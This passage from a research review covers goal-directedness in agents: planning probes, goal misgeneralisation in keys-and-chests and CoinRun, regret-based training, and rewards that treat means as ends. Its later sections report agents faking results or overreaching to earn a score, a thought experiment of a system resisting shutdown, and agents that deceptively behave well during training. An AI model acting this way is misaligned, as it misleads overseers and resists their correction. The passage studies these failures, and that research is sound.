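The version that chose a new code at every step found some successes early on but couldn't learn from them. Keeping a code for longer therefore seems to help the agent with credit assignment (working out which decisions mattered) as well as exploration. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments with simulated ants, by contrast, exploration accounted for most of the benefit of hierarchy.

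Internal RL did not discover from reward which subgoals were worth pursuing. The experts in the recordings already pursued the right ones, and the test only required pursuing them in a new order. A corridor agent would first need recordings of other agents fetching the key. The researchers also trained the robot's experts by giving them the direction to walk and extra reward for going that way. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because they designed their tasks to have this structure and have yet to test the method on large language models.

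### Language models

Evidence for hidden plans in language-model agents is weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, while it navigated a grid. The best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guesses among four directions. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes weren't working out the route themselves. The study concludes that the model represents a rough plan beyond its next action.

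Random guessing is an easy baseline for a probe to beat, because an agent in a grid often walks in a straight line. Suppose the agent repeats its previous move 60% of the time. A probe that predicts the next move correctly half the time, and always predicts that the agent will then repeat it four times, would get all five moves right 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 6.5% of the time without detecting a plan. The result for five moves is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found.

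*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to test whether three families of language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, represent information about upcoming text. It used activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with activations from another, to test whether that information affects the output. In all three families, larger models represented more information about what was coming at the end of a line. But strong probe results did not guarantee that patching would change the output. Planning that affects the output seems to depend on the model and its size. The study covers plans for text, so its results may not carry over to agents that act in an environment.

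### Search or many simple rules

Sceptics suggest that the networks may produce these results without searching for a plan, by following many learned local rules that work well together. A corridor agent needs only two rules: step left if it doesn't have the key, and step right if it does. Such an agent would follow the best route, and probes could predict its whole path. Writing "no key" into its activations would send it back to the left. Successful probes and interventions therefore don't rule out local rules.

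The two explanations predict different behaviour when the layout changes. If someone moved the key to +1, the two rules would send the agent the wrong way from the start, while an agent that searched for a route would turn right. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues gave examples of the network changing its routes when boxes were added or when walls appeared or disappeared during an episode. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards without retraining its planning layers, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both directions. Memorised moves don't easily explain these results, but the results also show that the ability is limited. On simple zigzag levels, the network solved every size up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upwards, however much time it had, whereas a complete search would have solved the larger levels given more time. When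 the researchers later made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, so its plans had probably weakened with distance.

A stricter test is whether the network compares alternatives. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed didn't match the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. Their 2025 study weakens that conclusion. On a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the activations before one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights behind this competition, both routes stayed active. The network therefore generates alternatives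 and chooses between them, but it evaluates them crudely, favouring whichever route reaches the box first. It searches by repeating simple local rules, so both explanations are partly right for this network.

The chess network also combines look-ahead with simpler habits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network "forgets" the correct move, and attributes the errors to learned preferences that override look-ahead rather than to a failure of look-ahead. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead, so researchers have to examine its activations as well as its play.

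## When a means is pursued as an end

An agent can keep pursuing a learned means after it stops being useful. Suppose the caretaker leaves the corridor's door open permanently, and the agent can see that it is open. Walking from the start straight to the goal is then worth 0.73, while fetching the key first is worth only 0.31. An agent that recomputes its values gives the key no value and walks to the goal. An agent with a fixed attraction to keys still goes to −4 first and loses 0.42. That agent treats the key as a terminal goal, although the key became attractive only because it led to reward.

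### Removing the payoff

While the door is locked, both agents fetch the key and go to the goal, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Researchers can distinguish them by making the key useless, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the agent still pursues it.

An agent that goes on fetching the key may not have a pull towards keys, though. It may have failed to notice the open door, or it may only be following the two rules from the previous section, left without the key and right with it, which fail when the key moves. Suppose the key now lies in a side passage, one step off cell +1:

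| Agent | Door open, key at −4 | Door open, key in the side passage |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes its values | straight to the goal, 0.73 | straight to the goal, 0.73 |
| Follows the two rules | key, then goal, 0.31 | stuck at the left wall, 0 |
| Has a pull towards keys | key, then goal, 0.31 | key, then goal, 0.59 |

A probe that finds the key in the agent's activations wouldn't show whether the agent treats the key as a means or an end, because the agent can represent it in either case.

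Further training may not stop the agent from fetching the key either. Suppose a Q-learning agent keeps its old value estimates when the door is already open, and has stopped exploring. It estimates a return of 0.31 from fetching the key first, and that is the return it gets. Its prediction errors are all zero, so it never learns that the direct route is now worth more.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind on trained networks. The agent moves through mazes containing keys and chests, and picks up any key it comes across. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward.

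The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent that collected all the keys it could find did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this, leaving chests unopened.

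Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned it partly because keys are less sparse than the rewards from chests. They give no figure for how often the detours happened. Their return curve shows much lower scores on the test mazes, but an agent that found the new mazes hard could also score low. The detours are better evidence of the learned goal because they took skill and served no purpose.

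This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The learned goal need not be a means to the reward. In another experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Like the lamp in the corridor, the end of the level had only been a sign of where the reward was.

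The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose actions and a critic that estimated values to train the policy. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, away from the place with the critic's highest value estimate. The value function can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent pursues, even when the agent learned its behaviour from that function.

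To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over devices d, which are policies that react to their current observations without pursuing a goal. The term η is the prior probability of each R or d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average, the behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of a reward function than by a device. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. For paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was 7%.

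The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. This matters for keys and chests because an agent that hoards keys may still open some chests.

### How training leaves the wrong goal in place

Training can correct a wrong goal only in situations where that goal leads to worse results than the right one. Suppose the corridor's door is open in 1% of training episodes. An agent that always fetches the key loses 0.42 in those episodes and nothing in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.004. Ordinary training may never remove a loss this small. If every door is open after training, the same agent loses 0.42 in every episode.

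Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal can lead to worse behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return can produce such a policy. The theorem does not cover how likely this is, which depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

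Their proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, level) = max v(level) − v_π(level)

An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. In the corridor, an agent that always fetches the key has a regret of 0 when the door is locked and 0.42 when it is open, so the adversary would keep choosing open doors until the agent stopped making the detour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels.

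They tested both kinds of training on a rebuilt version of keys and chests and on two mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. Most levels of keys and chests had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that separated the two goals had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but in the second kind seven of the keys are useless.

The share of training levels that must separate the goals to prevent misgeneralisation varies widely from task to task. With ordinary training, the agents in keys and chests kept misgeneralising until that share reached about 10%. The figure was also about 10% in one of the cheese mazes, but only 1% in the other. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels helped a great deal.

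Choosing levels by regret usually prevented misgeneralisation even when a much smaller share of levels separated the goals, but keys and chests was an exception. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the best possible return in a level, so the adversary estimates it from the agent's best return there so far. If the agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, the adversary takes one chest as the maximum and estimates low regret when the true regret is high. With this estimate, the more flexible of two adversaries did worse than ordinary training. When a solver supplied the exact maximum, the same adversary prevented misgeneralisation in all three environments, even when only 0.001% of the original levels separated the goals.

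The method also needs a source of the rare levels it selects and a correct reward in them. In the main experiments, the adversary could alter levels but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, training could prevent misgeneralisation even if the original set had no levels that separated the goals.

Watching the agent during training cannot replace such levels, because two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". In its example, an agent learns from labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict correct labels or to predict what the human engineer would say, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

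*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will favour. Agents learned to pursue one object, or two different objects in successive stages. The researchers then placed two objects in the same environment and measured how often an agent chose each one.

### Mixing value into the reward

In all these experiments the reward was correct, and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The reward itself can also treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a designer who wants to reward only the terminal goal but lets some of the value of instrumental goals slip in. If r is the true reward and V* the value function of the best policy, the designer's reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β when

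c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive constant c and some constant k. These constants only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't change which policy is best here. A β of 0 would be the true reward, and a β of 1 treats value entirely as reward.

One might expect a small β to be harmless or even helpful, since it rewards the agent for getting into promising situations. Marklund and colleagues show that it can produce the worst possible policy. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

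- In the common state the reward is 0. "Move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. "Move" leads to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps the agent in place.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent's task is to maximise its average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves waits an average of 15 steps in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

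For tasks without an end, V* adds up how far future rewards lie above or below the best average. Being at the instrumental goal saves the agent 15 steps of waiting, each worth 1.12, so its value is 16.8 higher than that of the common state. Mixing in 15% of this value gives the following rewards:

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
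| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Reward with β = 0.15 | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 |

The terminal goal still has by far the highest reward. But an agent that keeps moving now averages 1.26 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 1.66. Staying there is therefore the best policy under the new reward, although it is the worst under the true reward.

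With these numbers, the best policy flips when β passes about 13%. If M is 1,000 and the wait averages 100 steps, a β of 1.1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, flips the best policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. It suffices for ε to be below β/3 and M above 9/β².

The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the agent's reward for entering a state is 90% task reward and 10% value. An agent at +3 with the key gets 0.90 for stepping into the goal, which ends the episode, but 0.95 for stepping back and forth between +2 and +3 forever. So it would fetch the key and unlock the door but never enter the goal.

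Potential-based shaping avoids this because going back and forth adds no reward, whereas a conflated reward gives the agent more for every step it spends in a valuable state. For the same reason, the best policy stays the same if the designer rewards each action by its advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues for this point, but that study also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

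### When a slight mixture is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can stay as long as it likes in some states with high value but low reward. An ordinary game level often has both, because winning ends the level and the player can wait indefinitely just before the end.

In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, some agents pursued a means as an end when they learned Atari games from a reward function based on human judgements and demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function kept rewarding the agent for as long as it was on the top rung, so it stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

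The other cases are thought experiments. Therapists treat obsessive compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. An AI therapist with a conflated reward would earn some reward for each short success and nothing more once the patient was cured, so it might keep setting one-minute exercises. A system could also resist shutdown when the human wants it to shut down and the reward gives some credit for steps towards shutdown, because it could stay on to repeat those steps. This differs from the familiar argument that systems would resist shutdown because staying on is a means to almost any goal.

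A provider could fix the therapist once someone noticed the problem, but Marklund and colleagues expect another instrumental goal to cause trouble later. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari agents show that something similar happens in practice, but not how little conflation is enough in a large environment.

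The conflated reward is an instance of a broader problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a substitute reward hackable if it ever ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. Almost any imperfect reward might meet that condition. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect one particular imperfection and estimate the damage.

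### How human feedback produces the mixture

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices. A person sees two short clips of behaviour, h and h′, and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips:

P(h preferred) = σ(Σ r(h) − Σ r(h′))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference into a probability. But people also look at where a clip ends. A clip in which the agent has just taken the key looks better than one in which it has walked away from it, although neither contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people add the value of the final state:

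P(h preferred) = σ(Σ r(h) + V*(end of h) − Σ r(h′) − V*(end of h′))

Suppose each clip shows a single step and both start from the same state. The reward of that state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. The standard method doesn't account for value and attributes the choice to reward. In the corridor, a person compares stepping left from −3 onto the key, after which the return is 0.48, with stepping right, after which it is 0.39. The method therefore assigns 0.09 more reward to the state with the key.

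With enough such comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is full conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08. Longer clips bring more of the true reward into the comparison, so the method learns a mixture of the true reward and V*.

This result assumes unlimited data and people who know the value of every state. Real choices are noisier, and people can be wrong about what leads to reward. The ambiguity would remain, though, because a person who prefers the clip with the key may like keys or may only want the door open. A learner has to separate these two explanations, but the standard method explains the choice by reward alone.

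### What training instils

If training with reward can lead an agent to pursue keys, it is unclear what a more capable agent would learn to pursue. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that changes the network to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and is not generally the agent's goal. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, the training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise trash and pick it up, without the robot needing to think about reward.

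Turner proposes a choice that would reveal a "reward optimizer". Such an agent reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. He doesn't expect training to produce one, for several reasons:

- Selection for reward is equally selection for everything that always goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well.
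- Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things, such as food and friendship.
- The theorems that guarantee a policy with the highest reward assume that the agent tries everything. A real agent doesn't, and a capable one that wanted trash put away might avoid pressing its own reward button, because it would foresee that the extra reward would change what it wants.

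Turner limits the argument to model-free methods that train a policy directly, such as PPO. It doesn't cover a planner that runs value iteration on a known reward, because such a planner computes which actions bring the most reward. He also says he had not analysed agents that begin as language models. Their earlier training text may have discussed reward and scoring, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

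In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis accepts that agents go through a stage of relying on habits and partial goals, but expects training to push them further, toward becoming wrapper-minds, agents whose whole reasoning serves one fixed goal. A substitute goal such as "collect keys" may work every time in a narrow environment, but in a sufficiently varied one every such substitute eventually fails, and each failure brings a correction. An agent that often meets new situations can't store a habit for each of them, so it needs a process that generates new habits. Training would shape that process to serve the training goal. Ruthenis expects the resulting goal to correlate imperfectly with the training goal, but more closely the more varied the training is.

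A commenter on the essay objects that an agent with a different goal could behave well in training because it understands what training rewards, and so receive no corrections. More varied training might teach such an agent more about the training goal without changing its own goal. The commenter also finds the argument close to circular, since whenever an agent learns a different goal, one can say that the training wasn't varied enough. Ruthenis replies that agents won't be capable of this deception at the start, which gives training time to move their goals closer to the training goal, but he agrees that deceptive agents remain a danger.

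The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both expect agents to learn correlates of reward. They disagree about whether varied training keeps narrowing the gap between those correlates and reward itself. The keys-and-chests agent fits Turner's account because it pursued something that had correlated with reward. The CoinRun agent also fits, because its policy and critic ended up with different goals even though both learned from the same reward. It is hard to describe that agent as having adopted reward as its goal.

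Varying the training had the effect Ruthenis predicts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the training has to vary in ways that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels with the coin always at the end, and the agents still ran past it when it was moved. In one of their mazes, the cheese lay somewhere in a region near the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem explains this by showing that corrections stop mattering once the remaining failures are rare enough, so training can stop closing the gap between the learned goal and the right one well before that gap disappears.

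None of these experiments tests whether an agent can come to want reward itself. The networks' only input was the game, with no separate display of the reward, so an agent that wanted reward would still have gone for the coin or the chest.

Language-model agents are a better test because they can often learn how their work is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked.

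Faking a result suggests that an agent is pursuing something close to its score, as Ruthenis would expect, but it doesn't meet Turner's condition for a reward optimizer. On a task that the agent can't complete, faking may be the only way to get any credit, so the agent never has to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward. Several different goals are also close to the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that might pursue the reward for a whole episode and others that might pursue only the return on a single action. The two kinds behave alike in typical cases, but the second may be less likely to try to take over.

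A stricter experiment would give such an agent a task it can complete honestly and a way to earn the score without completing it, then remove the score and see whether it still does the work. An agent that continued might want the task done, but it might also be following a habit from training or suspect that it is still being scored.
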